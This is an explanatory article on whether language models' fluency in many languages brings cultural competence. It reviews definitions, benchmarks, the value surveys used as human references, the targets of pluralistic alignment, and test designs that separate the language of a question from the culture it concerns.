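# Multilingual fluency and cultural competence in language models, and how to test whether one implies the other

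## What fluency and cultural competence are, and why one might seem to bring the other

Large language models learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and use them to write new text. The leading models write correct and idiomatic prose in dozens of languages. Researchers call this skill fluency and distinguish it from cultural competence, which is how well a model's answers suit the customs, institutions and values of its readers. Users easily take fluency as a sign of cultural competence, because a foreigner who speaks perfect Korean has usually spent years among Koreans and learned their customs.

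A short answer can show fluency without cultural competence. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) asked language models in Spanish for the national emergency telephone number, without naming a country. One reply was just "911," which is right in Mexico and the United States but wrong in Spain, where the number is 112. A French question about when the constitution was signed got the date of the United States Constitution, 17 September 1787, although French is an official language in 29 countries and the United States is not one of them. Neither reply contains a mistake of grammar or vocabulary, so both would pass a test of language skill.

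### What "culture" covers

Fluency is the ability to understand and write a language correctly and idiomatically. Researchers measure it with language benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. The two replies lack cultural competence, which is harder to define because researchers in this field use the word "culture" to mean at least four things.

Cultural knowledge means knowing facts about a community's history, customs, institutions, expressions and everyday life. A model can know about a community's values without expressing them itself. For example, it might describe Japanese attitudes to divorce accurately but give a typical Swede's answer when a user asks for its own opinion. Cultural alignment is how closely the values a model expresses match those that researchers have measured in a given population. Cultural competence, in the strict sense, means using cultural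 knowledge appropriately with a particular person in a particular situation, without stereotyping that person. A model's default is the country, custom or value it assumes when the prompt names none.

A model can have learned a fact about a culture and still not use it by default. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese for the colour of a pumpkin, and it answered "orange". When they asked for the colour of a pumpkin in Japan, it answered "green", which is what most Japanese pumpkins are.

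A medical conversation can illustrate all four meanings. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) includes the norm that Afghan patients may hesitate to ask questions, out of respect for authority and politeness. A model has the knowledge if it can state this norm. It is aligned with Afghans on this point if its own answers about deference resemble theirs. It is competent if it notices that a patient is holding questions back and volunteers the information, but doesn't treat another Afghan patient who asks many questions as timid. Its default is the health system its advice assumes. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026), a small test with one model and one set of symptoms, found that the language of the prompt alone could shift the advice between the emergency room and a doctor's appointment. A Hindi speaker in San Francisco may need different advice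 from one in Delhi.

According to Varadarajan and colleagues, the idea of cultural competence comes from health care, where it described practitioners' ability to give effective care to patients with diverse values and beliefs. A clinician treats one patient at a time, so knowing the customs of the patient's country is only a start. Researchers on language models have kept this focus on the individual to different degrees. Varadarajan and colleagues require a model to infer a user's values from hints in the conversation and adapt to them. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) more loosely require appropriate responses to regional norms, moral frameworks, idioms and identities. In *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models*, Pawar, Park and colleagues (2025) prefer the broad term cultural awareness, which covers alignment and also the ability to recognise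 when culture matters. For example, it matters when deciding what counts as hate speech but hardly matters in arithmetic. Anyone reading a "cultural competence" score therefore has to check which of these abilities the test measured.

### The taxonomy of AlKhamissi and colleagues

AlKhamissi and colleagues offer the most useful classification of the tests. They hand-picked 20 well-known benchmarks, analyzed them from an anthropological perspective, and identified four ways the benchmarks frame culture.

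| Framing | What it takes culture to be | Example benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Facts, traditions and symbols that one can recall or identify, such as foods and holidays | CulturalBench, BLEnD, CultureAtlas |
| Preference | Moral, social or political attitudes that a group shares, usually taken from surveys or pooled ratings | Social Chemistry 101, MoralBench, NormAd |
| Dynamics | Something people enact in context, through talk, story and emotion | Moral Stories, CuLEmo, BLEnD |
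| Bias | Patterns of stereotype and discrimination in a model's output | BBQ, Social Bias Frames, BOLD |

The categories overlap. BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday life, appears under both knowledge and dynamics. AlKhamissi and colleagues place NormAd, which asks whether behaviour in everyday etiquette scenarios is acceptable, under preference. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026), which adopted the same scheme to label training data, uses NormAd as its example of dynamics. The scheme is more useful as a set of questions to ask about a benchmark than as a way to sort benchmarks into separate categories.

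"Bias" also has a narrower meaning here than a newcomer might expect, namely reliance on stereotypes. One BBQ item places two people, Tanisha Jackson and Jenny Huynh, at a courthouse and asks which one abstains from drugs. The text doesn't indicate which, so a model that picks either person has relied on a stereotype. A model that replies "911" to a Spanish speaker has assumed one country without stereotyping anyone. The taxonomy has no separate category for this default, which is a reason to test it on its own, as a fourth thing.

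AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that most prominent benchmarks mainly test knowledge and preferences. Both are easy to test at scale, because answers can be compared with an answer key or with survey percentages. But anthropologists mostly regard culture as something people do, dispute and revise. Although the sample of benchmarks is too small and too deliberately chosen to give reliable proportions, as the researchers acknowledge, it shows that a high score on a "cultural" benchmark is often weak evidence of how a model behaves.

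### How a model learns a language

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large amount of text, mostly from the web, and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. The training procedure compares these probabilities with what came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. The model learns grammar, spelling, facts and turns of phrase this way because they all help with prediction. The result is a base model, which continues text but has no particular tendency to answer questions.

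Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers first train the model on instructions paired with good responses. They then use preference data, in which a person or another model has marked one response as better than another, to train the model to favour the preferred kind. More recently they have added reasoning data, largely problems in mathematics, code and science with worked solutions. These datasets are far smaller than the pretraining text, but they strongly influence which of its many possible responses the model gives.

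### Why language might bring culture, and where the inference can break

One might reasonably expect a model that learns a language to learn about its speakers' culture too. Speakers of a language write most of the text in it, and they write about their own schools, courts, kitchens and funerals. A model trained to predict the next word of an Indonesian news report will do badly unless it learns something about Indonesian institutions. Training that teaches the model Indonesian grammar should therefore also teach it local facts and attitudes, and a prompt in Indonesian should elicit them. Linguistic theory offers modest support for this expectation. Pawar and colleagues cite the Sapir–Whorf hypothesis, whose weaker form, that language subtly influences how people absorb and express norms and values, still has support, although the strong form, that language determines thought, has been largely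 discredited. According to Mor-Lan and colleagues, researchers on multilingual models commonly assume that the language of a question is a proxy for its context.

Even at its best, though, the argument delivers a population and not a person. Suppose a model had learned the facts of every Spanish-speaking country perfectly. A question in Spanish would still leave the country open, and people seldom state what seems obvious to them. If the answer depends on the country and the language is the only clue to it, the most the model can do is weigh the possibilities:

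P(answer | question, language) = Σ P(country | language) × P(answer | question, country)

The sum runs over all the countries where the user might be. For the emergency number, some of the weight belongs on 112 and some on 911, so a careful assistant would name both or ask where the user is. The inference from language to culture is sound only if both factors on the right are sound, and the way developers build models gives at least three reasons to doubt that they are.

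A model may see little text in a language, or text that comes from another country. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) describes severe imbalances between languages in training data, with English far ahead. Where native writing is scarce, translations make up a larger share of the text. A model trained on an American parenting guide translated into Indonesian learns Indonesian grammar from it, but American ideas about parenting. Writers also leave out what people around them already know, so everyday customs may be scarce even in native text. In such cases the model has poor estimates of what is true or usual in the country, and naming the country in the prompt will not improve them.

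Models also share knowledge across languages, which is a large part of why they are useful in smaller languages. Han and colleagues summarise earlier work suggesting that a model maps input from different languages into a common internal space, often one that leans towards English, and converts the result back into the user's language. This is desirable for what they call universal knowledge, such as the percentage of the human body that is water. It is a problem for culturally adaptive knowledge, where the concept is universal but the right answer is local. They ask, as a hypothetical, whether the pull towards a common answer would make a model give "911" as the emergency number in every language. People show a similar effect. Veselovsky and colleagues note that Japanese learners of English, when asked in English what colour a pumpkin is, frequently answer "green". GPT-4o's "orange" looks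 like the same effect in the opposite direction. If this sharing helps a model write good Greek, then its fluency in Greek is weak evidence that it learned much from Greeks.

Post-training may skew the default further, because much of its material is written in English or translated from it. Han and colleagues report that developers usually make multilingual instruction data by translating English sets. They did so in their own experiments, using Google Translate to put 6,000 English exchanges into six languages. The requests in such data are the ones that English speakers thought to make, and the sample answers fit those speakers' surroundings without naming them. Sahu and colleagues add that the later stages concentrate on mathematics, code and reasoning, which leaves little room for culture in any language. A model could keep its knowledge of local facts but become more likely to answer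 as if from the United States. In the formula, weight would move to a country where the user probably is not. That failure is easier to repair than missing knowledge, since naming the country in the prompt may be enough, as it was for the pumpkin.

### The surveys that serve as a human reference

A researcher can check a model's answer about a country's emergency number in an almanac, but judging whether its values match a population's requires a measurement of that population. Most researchers use the World Values Survey, an international programme that has asked people about their social, political, economic, religious and cultural values in successive waves since 1981. It has reached over 120 countries with almost 90 percent of the world's population, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)*. The seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, has 97,220 respondents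 in 66 countries and territories, according to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*. A joint file with the European Values Study brings the total to 156,658 respondents in 92. An eighth wave began in January 2024, with fieldwork planned through 2026. If a researcher compares a 2026 model with the seventh wave, most of the survey answers will be four to nine years old.

Because hundreds of survey questions are hard to compare at once, the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced them to a map with two axes. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the axis from traditional to secular-rational values measures how important religious doctrine is in a society, and the axis from survival to self-expression values measures how far individuals plan their lives independently of obligations to kin. In a factor analysis of ten indicators, a statistical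 method for finding a few dimensions that underlie many answers, these two axes account for more than 70 percent of the variation between countries. A model that answers the same questions can also be placed on the map, and its distance from a country is a rough measure of its alignment with that country.

The map's makers observe that societies tend to move towards its secular and self-expressive corner as they grow richer, better educated and longer-lived, and they call this an "emancipatory moral progression". A tester need not accept that interpretation, and can treat a model's position in that corner as showing only how close the model is to different populations.

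The other common reference is older. Geert Hofstede, a psychologist at IBM, collected answers from over 100,000 people in 50 countries and three regions between 1967 and 1973, according to the summary *Hofstede's Cultural Attitudes Research*. Factor analysis gave him four dimensions:

- power distance, or how readily people accept unequal power;
- individualism as against collectivism;
- uncertainty avoidance, or how uneasy ambiguity makes people;
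- masculinity as against femininity, the first of which stands for competitiveness, ambition and material success.

Later research added a fifth dimension, long-term versus short-term orientation, with the help of a questionnaire from China, and then a sixth, indulgence versus restraint (*Diversity in Groups*). Six scores per country are convenient, and language model researchers often use them, but the original four are based on data from employees of one company half a century ago.

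Hofstede's scores and the Inglehart–Welzel map both describe countries. *Fashion founded on a flaw* (2013), a critique of research on national culture, warns against using such figures to describe individuals, a mistake known as the ecological fallacy. Hofstede gave a similar warning about his own dimensions. If half of a country's people answer 0 to a question and half answer 100, the average is 50, which describes none of them. A model could match a country's averages on every question, and so count as perfectly aligned, while treating each user from that country as the average citizen. Cultural competence, as clinicians first used the term, was supposed to prevent this kind of stereotyping.

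## Deciding whose culture counts and what a good result would be

Before writing questions for a test of cultural competence, the tester has to decide what counts as a good answer. People in every country disagree, for example, about how a model should advise a user on family duty. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) separate the question of what the model should do with such disagreement from the question of whose judgments determine whether it has succeeded. Of the 70 works they reviewed, some of them from neighbouring fields, only 29 specified both.

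### Four targets for the same question

Suppose a woman tells a model that her father can no longer live alone and asks what she should do. She adds that she cannot give up her job and that he wants to stay in his own flat. In a hypothetical survey in her country about what an adult child should generally do in this situation, 60 percent said the child should take the parent in, 30 percent preferred paid care in the parent's home, and 10 percent preferred a care home. This example shows how four reasonable targets can conflict.

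The tester might want the model to reproduce the spread of opinion in the population. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call this distributional pluralism: the model is as likely to give each answer as the population is. Wu and Bodhwani write it as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where x is the question, y an answer, g the population, and M and H stand for the model and the humans. If the tester put the survey question to the model 100 times, about 60 replies should favour taking the parent in. A model that gives the majority answer every time fails. One common measure of the error is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the shares. Here it is ½ × (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.4, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap.

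This target suits a model that stands in for a population, for example to pilot a survey. It suits personal advice less well, since one user in ten would get the care-home answer by chance. Sorensen and colleagues add that such a model would often repeat harmful opinions if they are common, and that a general-purpose assistant has no obvious population to match. Survey answers may also be a poor guide to what people want in a particular case. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave a standard values questionnaire to more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and asked them to rank the values that mattered in concrete situations. The questionnaire predicted which of two values a person would rank higher only about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

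A second possible target is to adapt to what the individual signals. The nearest term in Sorensen and colleagues' scheme is steerable pluralism, in which a model faithfully reflects the value, group or school of thought it is told to reflect. In conversation the signals are usually less explicit, like the hints in CCBENCH. For the woman in the example, a good answer would recommend paid care in her father's flat, even though only 30 percent of her compatriots prefer that in general. This target is the closest to what clinicians meant by cultural competence.

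The danger is that a model will respond to a thin signal with a stereotype. Wu and Bodhwani therefore distinguish a model that moves when someone names a group from one that moves in the right direction. They suggest comparing its distance from the group's real answers before and after:

improvement = D(default answers, group's answers) − D(steered answers, group's answers)

D is any measure of distance between two sets of answers, such as total variation. The result is positive only if naming the group brought the model's answers closer to those of its members. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend including questions on which groups barely differ, because a faithful model's answers to those should barely change. A model can also make the opposite error and erase real differences between groups. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) proposes measuring whether answers for different groups remain distinguishable.

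The tester might instead want the model to present the range of reasonable views. Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism, after the political scientists' term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. They count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. A reply that explained all three kinds of care would pass. Wu and Bodhwani score such replies on coverage, the share of human-supported views that the model mentions, and validity, the share of the model's views that humans support. A reply that gave two of the three kinds of care and one view that nobody supports would score two thirds on both. If testers measured only coverage, a model could raise its score by listing every view it could generate.

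Presenting a range of views encourages users to think for themselves, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and a poor choice can give a fringe opinion the same standing as a common one. Wu and Bodhwani found no eligible study that checked whether a model's range of views was right for a particular country or subgroup.

The last target, which lies outside the three kinds of pluralism, is a model that keeps the same values everywhere and adapts only its manner and the local facts it uses. A developer may want this. The model could be more formal in Japanese and look up local care costs, benefits and legal duties, but it would give the daughter's livelihood and the father's wishes the same weight in every country. OpenAI's published policies combine this target with some adaptation. The *Model Spec* (2025), since revised, treats human safety and human rights as paramount, while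 *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) promises to reflect local norms and values, within limits.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) scores advice on personal dilemmas from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist) and compares it with national averages from the World Values Survey. In one worked example, India's average on women's careers after marriage converts to 2.08, so advice that scores 3.9 counts as 1.82 points too individualist. A developer who thinks women everywhere should be equally free to work would consider that advice correct, and would be alarmed by a model whose advice matched India's average.

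The constant values may themselves reflect the cultural perspectives of the specific groups of people who write the principles on which developers train models, as Pourdavood (2026) points out in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* Manner and values are also not always easy to tell apart. If the model suggests that the woman consult her elder brother first, this could be a local courtesy or deference to male authority. Anthropic, which has studied the values its Claude models express in 20 languages, is unsure how much variation is desirable.

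The table applies the four targets to three possible replies to the woman.

| Reply | Match the population | Adapt to the individual | Present the range | Keep values constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take him in," every time | Fails: 100 percent of replies against 60 percent of people | Fails: ignores her job and his wishes | Fails: one view of three | Unknown without replies for other countries |
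| Paid care in his flat, because of her job and his wishes | Fails if every user gets it | Passes | Fails: one view of three | Passes if the same facts lead to the same advice elsewhere |
| All three options, with no recommendation | Has no single position to count | Fails: ignores what she has ruled out | Passes | Passes if users elsewhere get the same options on the same terms |

The target also determines the design of the test. A tester can judge the range of views from a single reply, but needs many repetitions to estimate a spread of opinion. Checking whether a model adapts requires users who give different signals, and checking whether it stays constant requires matched questions for several countries. For an assistant that gives personal advice, the most defensible aim seems to be adapting to the individual within some constant limits, which most tests that use survey data do not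 measure.

### Language, country or community

Whichever target the tester chooses, they must define "local" by some unit, and language is the easiest to use. *CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of datasets and methods, found that 72.8 percent of the papers it covered used language as their main stand-in for culture and 22.2 percent used a country or region. Wu, Chin and colleagues (2025), who examined 105 benchmarks of cultural alignment, found that region made up 37.9 percent of the group labels and language 28.9 percent. Some researchers don't distinguish between language and culture. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), for example, labels the ten cultures in its benchmark with the names of languages.

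Researchers use language as a proxy for culture because every prompt is written in one, while users often leave out their country, health system and beliefs. But *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out that a question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Arabic is an official language in countries from Morocco to Oman. English is an even poorer guide to culture. On Jeripity Venkata's scale, Nigeria is the most collectivist of the ten countries at 1.94 and the United States is one of the most individualist at 3.52, yet the study used English for both. If a test scored English answers against the average of the two, its target would fit neither country.

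An ambiguous unit can still be useful if the tester wants to know which culture a model defaults to. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) prompted models in Portuguese and compared the answers with survey data from Portugal and Brazil, whose values differ. They deliberately didn't name a country, so that the answers would show the models' default. Even so, they concluded that examining alignment at the national level may be too simplistic.

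The data from Yao and colleagues support that conclusion. On the values questionnaire, demographic groups within a culture differed by 0.306 on average, and whole cultures by 0.354. Knowing that someone is Japanese rather than Korean is therefore only slightly more informative than knowing their age group, sex or region. All four cultures are Asian, and three share a Confucian history, so a comparison with Sweden or Nigeria might show a larger gap between countries. Even so, a tester who recruits only students in a capital city could easily mistake their views for the country's.

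National averages can also hide serious errors about minorities. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, where 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still predicts 50 percent overall, so its total variation distance is zero for the whole population but 0.6 for each group. Few benchmarks would detect this, because 97.1 percent of the datasets that Wu and colleagues examined focus on the majority.

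Most surveys have too few respondents to describe smaller groups within a country. The seventh wave of the World Values Survey has roughly 1,470 respondents per country on average. A minority that makes up 3 percent of the population would account for about 44 respondents, too few to estimate a percentage with a margin of error smaller than about 15 points in either direction. A tester who needs to know about such a group has to recruit its members separately.

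Even with the right people, the wording of the question matters. Yao and colleagues asked participants for both their personal views and what their community expects, and the answers differed. For example, a daughter may report that people in Singapore are expected to look after their parents, but privately favour a care home. When language models played members of each culture, their answers were nearly always closer to the perceived expectations than to the personal views. A test that uses perceived norms as its reference will therefore tend to give models better scores than one that uses personal views.

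### Is culture more than facts and proxies?

Some critics think the problem goes beyond the choice of unit. In *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025), Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman argue that researchers have no shared theory of culture and so use proxies instead. Some proxies represent the group, such as nationality, and others represent the content, such as food, etiquette or survey answers. In 40 percent of 57 papers from 2022 to 2024, researchers acknowledged that they covered only a few cultures, and in about 37 percent they acknowledged that their proxy was limited. In *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) similarly criticize static demographic categories and superficial facts.

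Zhou and colleagues criticize benchmarks and training sets that collect cultural facts from online discussion, because such text mostly records what people have noticed about a culture. For example, Americans in the Midwest say "pop" for a fizzy drink, which marks them as Midwestern. Once other people notice this, "Midwesterners say pop" becomes common knowledge, separate from the habit itself. Such statements reflect the outlook of whoever wrote them, perhaps a visitor with culture shock. They leave out habits that nobody remarks on, and they can persist after the habits have changed. People still describe an "authentic" Pittsburgher in terms that go back to the city's industrial working class, though many residents now work in health care or higher education. A model that scores well on such facts may have learned mainly what people say about each other.

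Bagheri Nezhad (2026), in *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, accepts much of this criticism but argues that proxies are still useful as "partial windows" onto culture if researchers limit their claims to what they tested. Zhou and colleagues propose aiming for localisation instead of general cultural competence. A developer then has to name an application and an audience, and can choose the unit to suit them. For a health chatbot, they suggest, differences in medical literacy may matter more than nationality.

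The reply is convincing where the proxy matches whatever causes the answer to vary. Governments set emergency numbers, so the country is the right unit for testing them, and no theory of culture is needed. Views on caring for parents also vary with generation, religion and income, so a national figure is a much weaker guide to how a model should advise a particular daughter. The critique therefore barely weakens a test of local facts, but it greatly weakens the claim that a model "understands Korean culture" because it passed one.

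### What a test report should declare

Wu and Bodhwani and Bagheri Nezhad both recommend that researchers publish these choices along with the scores. Taken together, their advice suggests that a report should declare:

- the target, and what the model should do when people disagree;
- the unit, including the language varieties and minorities that the test leaves out;
- the human reference: who answered, when, how many there were in each group, and whether they gave their own views or their community's;
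- who wrote the questions, in which language, and whether the tester translated them;
- the exact prompts, the answer format and the number of repetitions;
- who graded the answers, and how often the graders disagreed;
- the uses to which the result applies, such as medical advice in Mexican Spanish.

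## Designing a test that separates language from culture

When a model answers Danish questions about Denmark badly, it may be poor at Danish, lack information about Denmark, or both. Researchers use two designs to separate these explanations. One compares many models to check whether those with better Danish also express values closer to those of Danes. The other tests one model at a time and varies the language of a question independently of the country it concerns.

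### Comparing models of different language ability

Rystrøm and colleagues compared three models from each of two families in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. Google's Gemma 2 models differ mainly in size, from 2 to 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o are successive products that also differ in their post-training.

The researchers told each model to "imagine surveying 10 random people" on a topic and to summarise what each person said, because models asked directly for their opinion tend to agree with whatever the question proposes. The prompt named no country. The topics were 35 items from the joint World Values Survey and European Values Study file, such as divorce, abortion, confidence in the press and rule by the army. Five wordings of each topic and ten wordings of the instructions gave 1,750 possible prompts,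 from which the researchers drew 300 for each model and language. They discarded replies in the wrong language or format, which left 111 to 299 for each pairing of model and language.

Another language model then labelled each imagined person as for, against or neutral, and the researchers calculated a value polarity score:

value polarity score = people in favour / (people in favour + people against)

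If seven people are in favour, one is against and two are neutral, the score is 7/8, or 0.875. The human equivalent is the share of survey respondents who take the affirmative side, weighted to represent the population.

The researchers compared a model with a population using Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two lists rank the same items. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The example below uses invented figures for four topics.

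| Topic | Danes in favour | Rank | Model's score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce | 0.90 | 1 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Abortion | 0.80 | 2 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Death penalty | 0.20 | 3 | 0.40 | 3 |
| Army rule | 0.05 | 4 | 0.30 | 4 |

The model swaps the top two topics, which still gives a high Spearman correlation of 0.8. But its scores are off by 18 percentage points on average, and its estimate of support for army rule is six times the actual figure. Spearman correlation measures only the order, so it is a looser standard than distributional pluralism, which requires the shares themselves to match.

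A model that answers at random cannot correlate with any population, so a more consistent model may score higher even if its average answers are no closer to people's real views. The researchers therefore also measured self-consistency, the correlation between a model's scores when it was asked about the same topics in different words. Resampled human survey answers scored between 0.66 and 0.84 on this measure, and the models scored lower in every language.

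The researchers combined these measurements in a mixed-effects regression, which estimates the influence of several factors at once and gives each model its own starting level:

alignment = α(model) + β₁ × self-consistency + β₂(family, language) × language ability + error

Language ability is the model's average score on three or four benchmarks in that language. The regression estimates its coefficient, β₂, separately for each family and language. A positive β₂ means that, at a given level of self-consistency, the more able models in that family were better aligned. Each p-value in the table is the probability of a coefficient at least that far from zero if ability and alignment were unrelated.

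| Family | English | Danish | Dutch | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| OpenAI | 0.11 (p = 0.04) | 0.009 (p = 0.89) | −0.19 (p = 0.004) | 0.089 (p = 0.10) |

The Gemma results partly support the inference from fluency to culture, since better language ability went with better alignment in all four languages. OpenAI's models clearly showed this pattern only in English, and in Dutch the relation was negative. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that there may be a threshold. A weak model that improves in a language also gets better at following instructions and learns more facts, both of which help it describe a population. Past the threshold, other influences such as post-training may matter more.

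Self-consistency had a much larger coefficient, 0.62. The best alignment scores were only around 0.4. Most pairs of countries in the survey data have correlations between 0.7 and 0.95 on the related Pearson measure, so a model that copied another country's answers would probably have scored higher.

The researchers also tested whether each of the six models was closer to American values than to local ones. Five were in Dutch, three were in Danish, and none were in Portuguese, where "local" meant Portugal and Brazil. The researchers had expected Danish and Dutch answers to lean towards local values if alignment came from pretraining, and towards American values if it came from post-training, which is mostly in English. Neither explanation fits all of the results.

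### What a comparison between models can show

These coefficients come from the study's preprint. In the published version, Rystrøm and colleagues added a third model family, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2. They again found a positive relation for Gemma in every language, and inconsistent relations for OpenAI and OLMo. These models are now several generations old, so the study is more useful as a design than as a description of current systems.

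The researchers collected thousands of replies, but each family in the preprint has only three models. The average Dutch scores of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o differ by less than half a point, so the negative Dutch coefficient depends largely on how GPT-3.5 Turbo compares with its two successors, and one unusual model could have reversed it.

The benchmarks used to measure ability also test more than fluency. The English ones include school mathematics and programming. The Danish ones include idioms, and the Portuguese ones include the Brazilian bar exam, which requires local knowledge. A tester who wants to measure only fluency should use tests of grammar, comprehension and idiomatic writing.

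Controlling for self-consistency makes sense if the aim is to separate values from noise. But better Danish may itself make a model more consistent in Danish, in which case the control removes part of the benefit the tester wanted to measure. A hospital choosing between two models for Danish patients will get that consistency along with the fluency, so it should look at the results both with and without the control.

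The most basic limitation is that the researchers used language as a proxy for culture. They treated a Danish prompt as coming from a Dane, and never asked about Danes in English or about Americans in Danish. A low score could mean that the model lacks knowledge of what Danes think, or that it has this knowledge but doesn't apply it just because the prompt is in Danish.

### Crossing the language with the culture

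A tester can separate language from culture by writing questions about two countries and asking every question in both countries' languages. For example, the question of when children start preschool has different correct answers for the United States and China, and the tester can ask the model about either country in English or Chinese. The percentages of correct answers below are invented.

| | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
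|---|---|---|
| Questions about the United States | 80 | 70 |
| Questions about China | 60 | 65 |

A translated benchmark covers only the top row, and would suggest that the model is 10 points worse in Chinese. A tester who asks Americans' questions in English and Chinese people's questions in Chinese compares 80 with 65, and cannot tell how much of the gap is due to the language and how much to the subject. With all four cells it becomes clear that Chinese is a handicap on American questions but an advantage on Chinese ones. The benefit of matching the language to the culture is the difference between those two effects:

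matching effect = (65 − 60) − (70 − 80) = 15 points

Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, ran this kind of test on eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They extended BLEnD, the set of questions about everyday life, to 9,500 questions in seven languages, with 500 for each pairing of language and culture. They asked about all seven places in English, but to limit the cost, they used each other language only for questions about its own country or region and the United States.

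Models generally did better on a culture's questions in its own language. Averaged over the eight models, scores on Chinese questions were 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English, and scores on Indonesian questions were 15.7 points higher in Indonesian. Scores on Iranian questions were 0.95 points lower in Persian than in English, partly because some of the models had seen little or no Persian. The advantage elsewhere is notable because models usually do worse outside English. On a translated test of general academic knowledge, for example, the small model Llama 3 8B scored 64.4 percent in English and 54.5 percent in Chinese.

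The other comparison, between cultures in the same language, gives less support for treating fluency as a sign of cultural knowledge. When the researchers asked in Spanish, seven of the eight models scored higher on questions about everyday life in the United States than in Spain. The gap was only about one point for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Llama 3 8B scored 74.5 on questions about the United States and 58.9 on those about Spain. A user who judged it by its answers in Spanish about American habits would have overestimated its accuracy about Spain.

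Translation could also explain Ying and colleagues' matching effect. The questions about China were written in Chinese and translated into English, while those about the United States were written in English and translated into Chinese. If translation makes a question slightly less clear, models will do better in the original language even if they know the culture equally well in both. Four specialists reviewed 100 of the new translations and gave 97.8 percent of them full marks, so gross errors are unlikely. A stricter test would translate each question out of its original language and back again, so that no version has an advantage.

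### When the questions differ between languages

A crossed design only works if the questions about each culture are the same in every language. In *CultureScope*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested models on Chinese and Spanish culture, each in English and in the local language. They used a language model to extract cultural facts from web pages and turn them into about 44,000 questions. But they built the English and local-language sets from different pages, so a lower score in Spanish could mean that the Spanish questions were harder.

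That makes their most striking result hard to interpret. Every model scored lower on Spanish culture in Spanish than in English, with GPT-4o falling from 87.5 percent in English to 76.1 percent in Spanish. Ying and colleagues' results for China and Indonesia might lead one to expect the opposite.

Differences between models are more reliable, because all the models answered the same sets. On Chinese culture, the Chinese model Qwen3 8B scored 9.7 points higher in Chinese than in English, whereas GPT-4o scored 0.7 points lower. Differences in question difficulty cannot explain why the two models' scores changed in opposite directions. The benefit of using a local language evidently depends on the model as well as the culture.

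The researchers also conclude that adding multilingual training data does not necessarily improve cultural understanding. They base this on PolyLM, a family of models with extra multilingual training, which did much worse than Qwen models of similar size. However, the smaller PolyLM model answered only 11 percent of the English questions about Spanish culture correctly, even though many were multiple-choice or true/false. A model that does worse than guessing has probably failed to follow the instructions, in which case its score is weak evidence of what it learned from multilingual text.

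### Allowing for weaker command of the language

Even studies that ask the same questions in English and the local language disagree about which works better. In *CulturALL* (2026), the score on English translations was 36.4 percent, about 8 points lower than on the native-language originals. In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which tests cultural sensitivity, the averages across seven countries were almost identical, at 47.48 percent in the local language and 47.54 percent in English. Scores were higher in the local language for Spain, France and Germany, but higher in English for Turkey, South Korea, India and Japan.

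*The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a local language might help a model retrieve local knowledge, but that the model might also understand that language less well than English. The score combines both effects, so a model can score higher in either language. To separate the effects, the researchers used culture-neutral questions to estimate the handicap of the language itself, then subtracted it from the gap between the two languages on cultural questions. They did this for 13 languages and about 80 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

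Neutral and cultural questions may differ in difficulty, so the researchers didn't subtract percentages. They used a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between ability θ and difficulty b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Each model has a separate ability for each type of question in each language, while a question keeps the same difficulty when translated. The advantage in access to knowledge is then

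knowledge gap = (θ local − θ English on cultural questions) − (θ local − θ English on neutral questions)

In the main results, every model did better on neutral questions in English than in any local language, by 0.79 on average. With a gap that large, a model that answered 70 percent of equally difficult questions correctly in English would get about 51 percent in the local language. Results on cultural questions were mixed, with the local language ahead mainly in Chinese and French. After the gap on neutral questions was subtracted, the local language had the advantage in 98 percent of model-language combinations.

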